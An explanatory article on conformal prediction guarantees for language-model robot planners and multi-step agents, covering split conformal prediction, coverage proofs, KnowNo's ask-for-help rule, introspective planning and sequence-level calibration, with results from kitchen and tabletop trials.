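# Conformal guarantees for language-model planners and multi-step agents

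## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward. It needs no access to the model's internals and assumes very little about the data, which has made it popular in machine learning. In recent years researchers have applied it to language models that plan and act, where an incorrect answer can lead to the wrong action.

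A language-model planner is a language model that proposes the next action of a robot or program, based on an instruction and what the system has observed so far. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using software tools or a body, and sees the results of its actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that break goals into plans, call tools, retrieve documents and keep a memory, often while exchanging messages with other agents. A step is one decision by the agent, such as a movement or a tool call. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end. Papers also call it a trajectory, a sequence or a run.

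*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person telling a robot in a kitchen to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are several bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The planner lists a few candidate actions, such as picking up the plastic bowl or picking up the metal bowl, and assigns a probability to each. An episode might continue with the robot picking up a bowl, the camera recording the new scene, and the planner proposing to open the microwave door. The episode ends with heated food or, if the robot chose the metal bowl, possibly a fire.

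The planner's probabilities are unreliable. A language model may assign 95% to an option when options of that kind are right only half the time. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to measure how low the model's probability for the correct answer tends to fall, then sets a cutoff to match, without changing the probabilities themselves.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, named for keeping the calibration examples separate from the training data. Full conformal prediction is more general, but it retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model. The recipe below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

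1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y): a number for how badly the answer y fits the input x according to the model, where higher is worse. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Collect a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of the correct answer in each.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, q̂.
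4. For a new input, keep every candidate answer whose score is at or below q̂. Those answers form the prediction set.

Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled kitchen scenes and wants α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the prediction set for a new scene contains every option to which the planner assigns a probability of at least 0.38. If there are two bowls on the counter, the planner might assign 0.50 to the plastic one and 0.41 to the metal one, and both go into the set. KnowNo, the planning system of Ren and colleagues, would then ask a person to choose. If there is only one bowl and the planner assigns it 0.93, the set contains only that bowl.

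Coverage means that the prediction set contains the correct answer, and miscoverage means that it does not. Under a conformal guarantee, coverage has probability at least 1−α if the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Informally, each of them was equally likely to be the new case. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker assumption because it also holds for draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent.

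The proof is short. The correct answer to the new input also has a score, which nobody knows yet; call it s*. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when s* ≤ q̂. Because the engineer fixed the score function before looking at the calibration set, exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores. Assume that no two scores are equal, and imagine sorting all n+1 of them, s* included. By exchangeability s* is equally likely to land in any of the n+1 places, and it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in place k or earlier. Therefore

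P(s* ≤ q̂) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

In the kitchen example this is 90/100, exactly the target. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the same argument to generated text and adds the matching upper bound. Rounding up raises coverage by at most 1/(n+1), so coverage is no higher than 1−α+1/(n+1) when the scores are distinct. Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

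The "+1" is there because the new case is ranked along with the calibration examples. With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the threshold is the 91st. The correction also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight examples and the same α, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. By convention it is then set to infinity. The guarantee still holds, but the prediction set is useless because it contains every possible answer.

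The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets become larger. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. For a planner with five options and α = 0.1, each option would then enter the set about 90% of the time, so the average set would contain about 4.5 options. The set would include the correct action 90% of the time, but the person who has to choose would learn almost nothing from it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score function the most important decision in the procedure, even though every choice gives valid coverage.

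The proof depends on fixing the score function before seeing the calibration data. In an exercise in the textbook, a user compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the more accurate one and computes the threshold on the same set, so the guarantee no longer holds. By the same logic, an engineer who rewrites a planner's prompt until the calibration scores look good needs a fresh calibration set afterwards.

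### An average over what?

The 90% in the kitchen example is a marginal guarantee, which means it is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. This doesn't quite match how the robot is used, because an engineer normally collects one calibration set and then runs the robot on thousands of new cases. If the 99 calibration scenes happened to be easy, the threshold is too strict and coverage across those thousands of cases falls below 90%.

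Vladimir Vovk studied how far short coverage can fall in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), where "inductive" is an older name for "split". Coverage here means the fraction of an endless supply of new cases that would be covered using one fixed calibration set. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, this coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. This is because replacing each calibration score with the fraction of the whole population whose scores are at or below it turns the n scores into n random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them.

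For 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101, so its standard deviation is about 0.03. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. About 46% of calibration sets give a long-run coverage below 90%, so an engineer who reports "90% coverage" based on the marginal guarantee has close to an even chance of overstating the deployed system's coverage. About 6% of calibration sets give a long-run coverage below 85%.

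A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with this. It holds for the calibration set actually drawn, except with a small stated probability δ:

P(coverage given the calibration set ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ.

The user gets this guarantee by running the same procedure with a more generous threshold. If the engineer takes the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, the chance that coverage falls below 90% drops from 46% to about 2.5%. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the sets get larger. Ren and colleagues chose this kind of guarantee for their robots, with 400 calibration examples and δ = 0.01. With more data, a smaller adjustment is enough, because the spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples as a rule of thumb, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

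Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the stronger promise requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores settle around their true distribution as n grows. The result also does not carry over to full conformal prediction. They construct a deliberately perverse score function for which that method's coverage drops to zero for a proportion of training sets that is close to α.

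Even a calibration-conditional guarantee holds only on average over new cases. A person standing in the kitchen would want a per-case guarantee that, for this instruction in this scene, the set contains the right action with probability 90%. The difference matters a good deal for safety. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%, with sets that always cover the first group and never the second. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised. If the large group were routine instructions and the small group were those that involve a flame or a knife, the sets would miss the right action for every instruction in the dangerous group.

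If the groups are few and known beforehand, a simple remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration examples. Every group then has its own marginal guarantee. But each group needs enough examples, and at α = 0.1 a group with fewer than nine gets prediction sets that contain everything.

This remedy does not work for inputs that vary continuously, and neither does any other. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a procedure gives per-case coverage for every possible distribution of the data, then for continuous inputs it must include each possible answer with probability at least 1−α at every input. For 90% coverage, a user could do as well by ignoring the data and returning all possible answers 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

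The proof contaminates the data very slightly. For any input x and any answer y, it constructs a second distribution that equals the real one except for a tiny probability of producing the pair (x, y). Under this second distribution, y is the correct answer at x, so the procedure must include y at x with probability at least 1−α. But if the contamination is small enough, a calibration set of n examples almost certainly contains none of it, so the procedure behaves almost identically under both distributions. It must therefore include y under the real distribution as well. The argument applies to both well-behaved and strange distributions.

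Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover written instructions, because they are discrete, but a similar problem arises in practice. Hardly any combination of instruction and scene occurs twice, let alone nine times, so a separate threshold for each case would again admit every option. Avoiding this requires stronger assumptions about the data or a weaker guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explores guarantees between the marginal and the per-case one, and recent work such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from the same impossibility result.

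### Losses other than a missed answer

Coverage treats every miss alike. Often the user cares about a quantity that comes in degrees, such as the share of relevant items that the output leaves out. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, bounds the expected value of such a loss:

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α.

L(λ) is the loss on the new case when the system runs at setting λ. A larger λ gives a more cautious output, such as a larger set. The procedure adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss to the calibration set, then picks the least cautious setting, λ̂, at which the average loss is at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure is the same as split conformal prediction. In one of the paper's experiments, the system marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of polyp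 pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987.

An expected loss of 0.1 could mean missing a tenth of every polyp or missing one polyp in ten completely, and the guarantee holds in either case.

It also requires that the loss be bounded and never rise as the output becomes more cautious. Without the second condition, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) finds that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one example should not change the chosen setting in a way that matters for the loss. A loss that never rises is one way to get stability, and other ways extend the method to losses that both rise and fall.

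*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses statistical hypothesis tests on independent calibration data to choose which settings to keep from a list of candidates. With probability at least 1−δ, every setting it keeps has an expected loss of at most α, whatever the shape of the loss.

All of these are guarantees about answers to a new case that resembles the calibration cases. But an agent may take fifty steps in an episode, and its earlier actions help determine what it sees at each step, which puts exchangeability in doubt. Lin and colleagues show with a simple counterexample that well-calibrated confidence at every step does not imply well-calibrated confidence in the whole episode. The owner of the kitchen is also worried about harm, which is an outcome that a named party wants to prevent, defined on the state of the world rather than the model's answers. The question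 is therefore what a guarantee about answers implies about the probability that a long episode ends in harm.

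## How does a robot planner decide when to ask for help?

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo to handle ambiguous instructions, and to their knowledge it was the first use of conformal prediction in language-based planning. Older planners such as SayCan combined a language model's score for each action with an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out. KnowNo adds a rule for when to ask for help. If the prediction set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. Lin and colleagues point out that this rule uses the size of the set in place of an uncalibrated confidence threshold. KnowNo also has a multi-step version, but the basic one makes a single decision per task.

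### Planning as a multiple-choice question

The planner first reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order to reduce any bias towards particular letters. It then prompts the planner to choose one of the five options by letter. The planner's probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option, and the nonconformity score is again one minus that probability.

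The method needs a correct answer to score in every calibration example. The fifth option, "not listed", is that answer when all four candidates are wrong. If "not listed" is correct and in the set, the person tells the robot the missing action.

The planner uses the probabilities of single letters that label the actions because the probability of a sentence describing an action depends on the sentence's length and wording. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers it, so a long description of the right action can get a lower probability than a short description of a wrong one. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" differ in wording but describe the same act, and the model gives them separate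 probabilities. Single letters avoid the length problem, and asking for options that differ in meaning mostly avoids the wording problem.

Ren and colleagues compared sentence probabilities with letter probabilities in a simulated tabletop task with a target success rate of 0.85. Where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help every time with sentence probabilities and 79% of the time with letter probabilities. The average prediction set held 4.06 of the five options with sentences and 2.17 with letters. Where the lengths varied least, the robot asked 32% of the time with sentences and 18% with letters. Correcting the sentence probabilities for length didn't reduce how often the robot asked (100% and 36%), so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that models' confidence is also more accurate when they answer a multiple-choice question.

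Suppose the robot gets the microwave instruction in three kitchens, and the person wants the plastic bowl each time. The probabilities are invented. As in the earlier example, the threshold is q̂ = 0.62, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.38.

| Option | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Kitchen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
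| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prediction set | both bowls | metal bowl | plastic bowl |
| What the robot does | asks | microwaves the metal bowl | microwaves the plastic bowl |

Kitchen 2 is a case of miscoverage, which the guarantee allows in up to one scene in ten at α = 0.1. The robot asks no question, so nobody gets a chance to stop it. A more cautious user could choose α = 0.05. If that raised the threshold to 0.70, options with a probability of 0.30 or more would enter the set, and the robot would ask in Kitchen 2 as well. It would also ask more often in kitchens where its first choice was right.

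### From coverage to finished tasks

What the user cares about is whether the robot does the task. Ren and colleagues make the connection in their Proposition 1. If the set contains only the correct action, the robot performs it. If the set contains the correct action along with others, the person picks the correct one. If the correct action is missing, the robot either does something wrong on its own or offers the person only wrong options, and the person halts it. The task fails only when the correct action is missing, so

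P(task completed) = P(correct action in the set) ≥ 1−α.

In KnowNo this bound is calibration-conditional. The inequality is ordinary conformal prediction. The equality needs several further assumptions, and the full list is:

- The calibration scenarios and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution of scenes, instructions and goals.
- Exactly one of the five options is correct.
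- The person always picks the correct option when the set contains it, and supplies the missing action when "not listed" is correct.
- The text given to the model describes the scene correctly.
- The robot succeeds at whatever action it attempts.

Ren and colleagues name the last two assumptions as the main limitation of their work. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that the person will answer correctly, and therefore not addressing how to make its questions easy to answer.

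The second half of Proposition 1 concerns how much help the robot needs. If the model's probabilities were the true ones, no other method with the same coverage would produce smaller sets on average. They are not, so this result is not guaranteed in practice. Smaller sets also do not always mean fewer questions. A robot whose sets have one member half the time and five members the other half has an average set size of three and asks about half its tasks, while one whose sets always have two members has a smaller average but asks about every task. The paper leaves minimising the number of questions to future work.

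The assumption that only one option is correct is easy to relax. If someone asks for a soda and would be happy with Coke or Sprite, the set needs to contain only one of them, because the robot will bring only one. During calibration, KnowNo uses the score of the acceptable option that the model rates highest. It applies this fixed rule to each example separately, so the examples remain independent draws and the proof still holds. Requiring the set to contain every acceptable option would raise the threshold to include the least likely one, and the robot would ask the person to choose between drinks they like equally.

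An instruction with several acceptable answers can look much like one where the person has a particular answer in mind. In one kitchen scenario, the instruction was to put the soda in "the drawer" when there were two drawers. The robot did not recognise the ambiguity. The set contained only the top drawer, which happened to be the one the person meant, but the authors attribute this result to the model's bias towards top drawers.

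### Tabletop and kitchen trials

In the simulated task, a robot arm rearranged three blocks and three bowls. The instructions were vague about attributes (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), numbers ("a few blocks") or positions ("next to" a bowl, when the person had one side in mind). The planner was Google's PaLM-2L. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials of each method for each type of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 0.85.

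"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with five alternatives. Simple Set treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, most likely first, until their total probability reaches the target. Ensemble Set does the same with the frequency of each answer across 20 different prompts. Prompt Set asks the model to write out the set, and Binary asks it to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain". No Help always takes the top option.

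KnowNo came closest to the target success rate overall, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. Prompt Set succeeded only 35% of the time when positions were vague. Chance alone would shift a success rate measured over 200 trials by about 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set, with the largest reductions in the more ambiguous settings.

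The method did not do best in every comparison. Binary did well at some success levels, but it doesn't let the user choose the level. Ensemble Set did well at lower targets but stopped improving at higher ones, and it used 20 times as much computation. In some scenes, none of its 20 prompts produced the right answer, so that answer got a probability of zero.

The kitchen trials used a real robot, an arm on a moving base in an office kitchen with drawers, waste bins and a microwave. Some instructions were potentially unsafe, and others required the planner to work out what a word like "it" referred to. The target was again 0.85. Simple Set used a setting that matched KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so that the amount of help each method asked for could be compared fairly.

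| Method | Language model | Correct plan | Finished task | Average set size | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set | PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| No Help | PaLM-2L | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | not run on the robot | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | not run on the robot | 2.50 | 0.86 |

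Asking for help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, but the robot finished only 76% of its tasks, nine percentage points below the target. The paper attributes the gap to the robot's movements, which succeeded about 86% of the time (0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75). It describes its guarantee as one on task completion, which assumes that the robot succeeds at whatever it attempts. That assumption failed in this kitchen, so although coverage held, the guarantee applied only to plans.

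When GPT-3.5, a worse model, was swapped in, the robot needed more help. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B, which should have nothing to do with the right action. Planning success still reached 87% because a person made up for the weaker model, but the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) later reran this experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo on KnowNo's 300 kitchen tasks. With a target of 0.8, the success rate was 0.79, and the planner asked for help in 85% of tasks.

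### Did the robot ask the right question?

A help rate of 67% could be good or bad, depending on how many of the instructions were ambiguous. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) give the example of a robot asked to bring a soda, whose prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple. The robot is right to ask for help, but it shouldn't offer the apple as an option. Neither the success rate nor the help rate captures this mistake.

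They therefore introduced several more measures. The exact set rate is how often the set contains all the options that fit the instruction and no others. The over-ask rate is how often the robot asks for help when the task is unambiguous. The over-step rate is how often the planner chooses wrongly when it is certain. They also counted how often the set contained an unsafe option.

One method gives the planner examples of careful reasoning to imitate. People mark the valid options for 400 tasks, and the language model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar tasks and puts their explanations in the prompt. The model then reasons about the new options before choosing a letter, and conformal prediction uses the letter probabilities as in KnowNo. In a variant called direct prediction, the model states which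 options are valid, without any calibration.

The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 safety-focused household tasks. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Measure (%) | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| Asked for help | 77.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Exact set | 37.5 | 58.0 | 93.0 |
| Over-ask | 51.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
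| Over-step | 35.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 |
| Unsafe option in the set | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The two conformal methods have similar success rates because both aim for 85%. But KnowNo asked a needless question in about half of the unambiguous tasks, while introspective planning did so in about one in sixteen. Better reasoning gives the correct option a higher probability, so the method can exclude more of the wrong ones and still reach its target. The difference was larger with the weaker GPT-3.5, where KnowNo asked needless questions in 88.5% of unambiguous tasks and introspective planning did so in 9%.

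The over-step rate is the most worrying number for KnowNo. The robot was wrong in about a third of the cases where it was sure enough to act alone, even though overall success was on target. The guarantee allows this because it limits wrong solo actions to a fraction α of all tasks, not of the tasks the robot does alone. The error rate on solo tasks can be as high as α divided by the share of tasks done alone. With α = 0.15 and 22.5% of tasks done alone, that limit is 67%. A robot that asks for help often can therefore meet its target and still be quite unreliable when it acts alone.

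Liang and colleagues also tested 200 scenarios that all involved safety. KnowNo's success rate stayed at 83%, while the four methods that relied on prompting alone, without introspective planning, fell to between 45% and 55%. This result favours calibration, but 64% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% for introspective planning with direct prediction. KnowNo therefore often relied on the person to reject the unsafe option.

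Direct prediction beats both conformal methods on almost every measure. Liang and colleagues present this as a trade-off, because direct prediction comes with no guarantee of success. The trade-off is smaller than it sounds. Direct prediction succeeded on 193 of the 200 test tasks. If those tasks are independent draws and nobody tuned the method on them, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above 93%. However, direct prediction doesn't let the user choose the success rate beforehand.

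The *AmbiK* benchmark tests when planners ask for help by pairing 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with nearly identical unambiguous ones. A good planner should ask about preferences, such as which mug to use, but not about things it can settle with common sense. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, KnowNo asked in 50% of the preference tasks and 52% of the unambiguous ones, so whether it asked was not a useful sign of ambiguity. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it never asked.

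The GPT results are somewhat suspect. Ivanova and colleagues report a conformal threshold of 1.00 for both models, but under KnowNo's rule a threshold of 1 would admit every option and make the robot ask for help every time. Their implementation may therefore differ from KnowNo's. The Llama result doesn't have this problem.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Later systems keep the rule but change what goes into it. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model to produce small sets by penalising it when a set contains a wrong action as well as the correct one. The paper tests a small model, Gemma3-1B, on missions in a grid world with six possible actions and a target of 95%. Before training, every set contained all six actions, so the robot asked for help at every step. Ordinary training cut this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty cut it to 9.7%. The penalty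 also raised the share of missions completed without help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Both trained models produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions, well above the target, so the robot may be able to ask even less often.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then selects a set of options from these descriptions and "none of the above". If the set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks for a human demonstration because it lacks the skill to carry out the instruction. The paper reports a 30% improvement in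 ambiguous scenarios over earlier systems that did not calibrate the model's choices.

Yuan and colleagues also treat multiple acceptable answers differently from KnowNo. Their score uses the acceptable option that the model rates lowest, so the set has to include every acceptable option. This makes the sets larger, but the robot doesn't guess at a preference the user never stated.

In *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), robots decide what to tell each other rather than when to ask a person. Two robots explore a simulated house to answer questions such as whether the washing machine is on. When one sees an object that might help the other, a language model judges whether the object is the target or is likely to be near it. The robot shares this information only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. The robots answered 68% of questions correctly in half the time that robots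 exploring by a fixed rule took to reach 65%. They finished all their questions in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594. Without the confidence filter, communication brought little benefit.

The filter clearly helped, but conformal prediction probably does not explain why. Zhang and colleagues describe a cutoff at the 60th percentile of the calibration probabilities for targets and the 82nd percentile for nearby objects. Cutoffs that high discard most of the correct judgements in the calibration set, whereas a cutoff set for 95% coverage would discard only about 5%. The experiment therefore supports filtering messages strictly, but the filter does not carry the usual coverage guarantee.

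### When the model hides its probabilities

All of these scores require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Zhang and colleagues therefore used Llama-3-8B, although they considered closed models more capable. Any other score would also work if it were fixed before calibration.

One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. LofreeCP, which Ivanova and colleagues adapted for robot planning, combines these counts with how similar the answers are in meaning and how widely they spread. On KnowNo's tasks it succeeded only 14% of the time, against a target of 80%. A shortfall that large means some condition of the guarantee failed. This may be because no threshold can put the right action in the set if the model never produces it, a problem that KnowNo's "not listed" option solves.

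Two systems for surgical robots score the instruction instead of the actions. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) has several language models rate how ambiguous a request is, and compares the ratings with those of 40 requests that people had labelled. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) uses ambiguity warnings from a language model and 120 labelled pairs of instructions and images. The system calculates how unusual a new instruction would be among the ambiguous examples and, separately, among the clear ones. The robot proceeds only if the instruction would be unusual among the ambiguous examples but not among the clear ones, and otherwise asks the surgeon.

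If new ambiguous instructions are exchangeable with the ambiguous calibration examples, at most a fraction α of them will be misclassified as clear. This guarantee comes from calibrating each group separately, the remedy described earlier, which KnowNo does not use. The surgical guarantee covers only whether the instruction is ambiguous, so a robot could still respond to a clear request with the wrong action.

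## How is a whole plan calibrated instead of a single step?

Heating food in a microwave takes several decisions, but the basic version of KnowNo handles only one. A simple extension would label every step of many episodes, pool the scores and compute one threshold from them. An engineer with 100 episodes of five steps each would seem to have 500 calibration examples.

Steps from the same episode are not exchangeable. At step three, the planner's prompt includes what the robot did at steps one and two, so swapping step three with step one would give a sequence that could never occur. The steps also share a kitchen and an instruction. If the instruction is vague, the planner may be unsure at all five steps, so five scores from one episode carry less information than five scores from different episodes. Ren and colleagues also point out that the robot's actions influence what it sees later.

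If each episode starts from an independent draw of scene, instruction and goal, the episodes are independent of each other, even if the steps within them are not. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each episode as one calibration example with a single score, an approach they call sequence-level calibration. This takes more labelling, because 100 episodes of five steps count as only 100 examples. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took them about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

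### One score per episode

Take an episode of T steps. Let x_t be the planner's prompt at step t, y_t the correct action, and s(x_t, y_t) the usual nonconformity score, one minus the planner's probability for that action. The score of the episode is

S = max over t of s(x_t, y_t).

An episode's score therefore comes from the step at which the planner was least confident in the correct action. If the correct actions had probabilities 0.88, 0.34 and 0.71, the step scores are 0.12, 0.66 and 0.29, and the episode's score is 0.66. The engineer computes the threshold q̂ from the n episode scores in the usual way, so a new episode's score is at most q̂ with probability at least 1−α.

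KnowNo applies q̂ at each step separately. The step set C_t contains every action whose score at step t is at most q̂. Standard conformal prediction would instead return a set of whole plans, containing every sequence of actions whose worst step score is at most q̂. A robot can't use that set because computing it requires the prompt from the last step, and by then the robot has already acted.

Ren and colleagues prove in their Claim 1 that the two constructions agree. A plan (y_1, …, y_T) belongs to the whole-plan set exactly when

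max over t of s(x_t, y_t) ≤ q̂ ⟺ s(x_t, y_t) ≤ q̂ for every t ⟺ y_t ∈ C_t for every t.

The largest number in a list is at or below a threshold exactly when every number in the list is. The whole-plan set therefore contains every combination of one action from each step set.

The average of the step scores, for example, would not work here, because whether a doubtful action at step one belonged in the set would depend on the planner's confidence at step three, which isn't yet available to the robot.

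In an example with invented numbers, suppose the engineer has 99 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, and the 90th smallest episode score is 0.70. The set at each step then contains every option whose probability is at least 0.30.

| Step | Correct action | Closest alternative | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the microwave door (0.92) | Pick up the plastic bowl (0.05) | opens the door |
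| 2 | Pick up the plastic bowl (0.50) | Pick up the metal bowl (0.41) | asks |
| 3 | Put the bowl in the microwave (0.64) | Put the bowl on top of the microwave (0.31) | asks |

The correct plan has step scores of 0.08, 0.50 and 0.36. The largest, 0.50, is below the threshold, so the plan is in the set, which contains four plans (1 × 2 × 2). The threshold is higher than in the single-step example because it has to cover three decisions at once. With the single-step threshold of 0.62, the robot would have carried out step 3 without asking.

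### What happens after a wrong action?

In the calibration episodes, every earlier action was correct. If the robot has picked up the metal bowl by mistake, it is in a situation that no calibration episode contains, and there is no reason to trust q̂ there. The guarantee may therefore seem to fail as soon as the robot makes a mistake.

Proposition 2 of Ren and colleagues extends the single-step guarantee to whole plans. With probability 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1−α of tasks. At each step, the proof uses the same three cases as the single-step argument. If the set contains only the correct action, the robot performs it. If the set also contains other actions, the robot performs the correct one with the person's help. If the set misses the correct action, the whole episode counts as a failure.

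The bound follows from comparing two copies of the same episode. In the reference copy, someone performs the correct action at every step, as in calibration. In the real copy, the robot follows its step sets. The two copies can diverge only at a step where the set misses the correct action, and a miss at any step means that the reference episode has a score above q̂. This happens with probability at most α, because the reference episode comes from the same distribution as the calibration episodes. Whatever the robot does after the first miss can't weaken the bound, since the episode already counts as a failure.

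The bound therefore doesn't limit what can happen in the rest of a failed episode. A robot holding the metal bowl might be confident at every remaining step, and so put the bowl in the microwave and switch it on without asking any questions.

The assumptions behind the single-step guarantee have to hold at every step. In the kitchen trials, 86% of movements succeeded. If failures were independent, three movements in a row would all succeed only 64% of the time. The proposition also assumes the number of steps is given, so it does not cover an agent that decides when to stop.

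### Several acceptable actions

The order of the actions often doesn't matter. If the task is to pick up three blocks, the robot can start with any of them, and its choice determines which blocks remain for the second step. The acceptable plans form a tree, so it is unclear which step scores should go into the maximum.

Ren and colleagues select one branch of the tree by applying their single-step rule at every step, so calibration follows the acceptable action that the planner rates highest. This leaves one sequence per episode, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. A miss still means that the step's set contains no acceptable action, because a set that leaves out the highest-rated one leaves out the others too. Proposition 4 gives the same bound as before.

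The person helping the robot must also follow the rule of choosing the acceptable option that the planner rates highest. Suppose the planner gives the blue block 0.45 and the green block 0.40, and both are acceptable. The person must choose the blue one. Choosing green would be truthful, but it would put the robot in a situation that never came up during calibration, which always used the higher-rated block. This doesn't matter in a single-step task, since either answer completes it.

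Because more than one option may be acceptable, Ren and colleagues show the options in order of the planner's probability and ask the person to choose the first acceptable one. Someone who mildly prefers a green option will sometimes choose it even when another acceptable option comes earlier in the list. It would be safer to have the person mark every acceptable option and let the program choose among them.

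### Sorting toy food

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a UR5 robot arm. Each trial used three of 28 toy food items. The arm had to put an item on a blue plate if a simulated person liked it and on a green plate if not. The planner's prompt listed only five likes and five dislikes, and the planner could not always infer the rest from common sense. For example, the person liked pears but not peaches.

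The target success rate was 0.75. As in the kitchen trials, the team matched Simple Set to KnowNo's planning success in simulation. It ran 50 trials of each of these two methods.

| Measure | KnowNo | Simple Set | No Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Finished task | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Steps with a question | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Trials with a question | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 |
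| Average set size | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |

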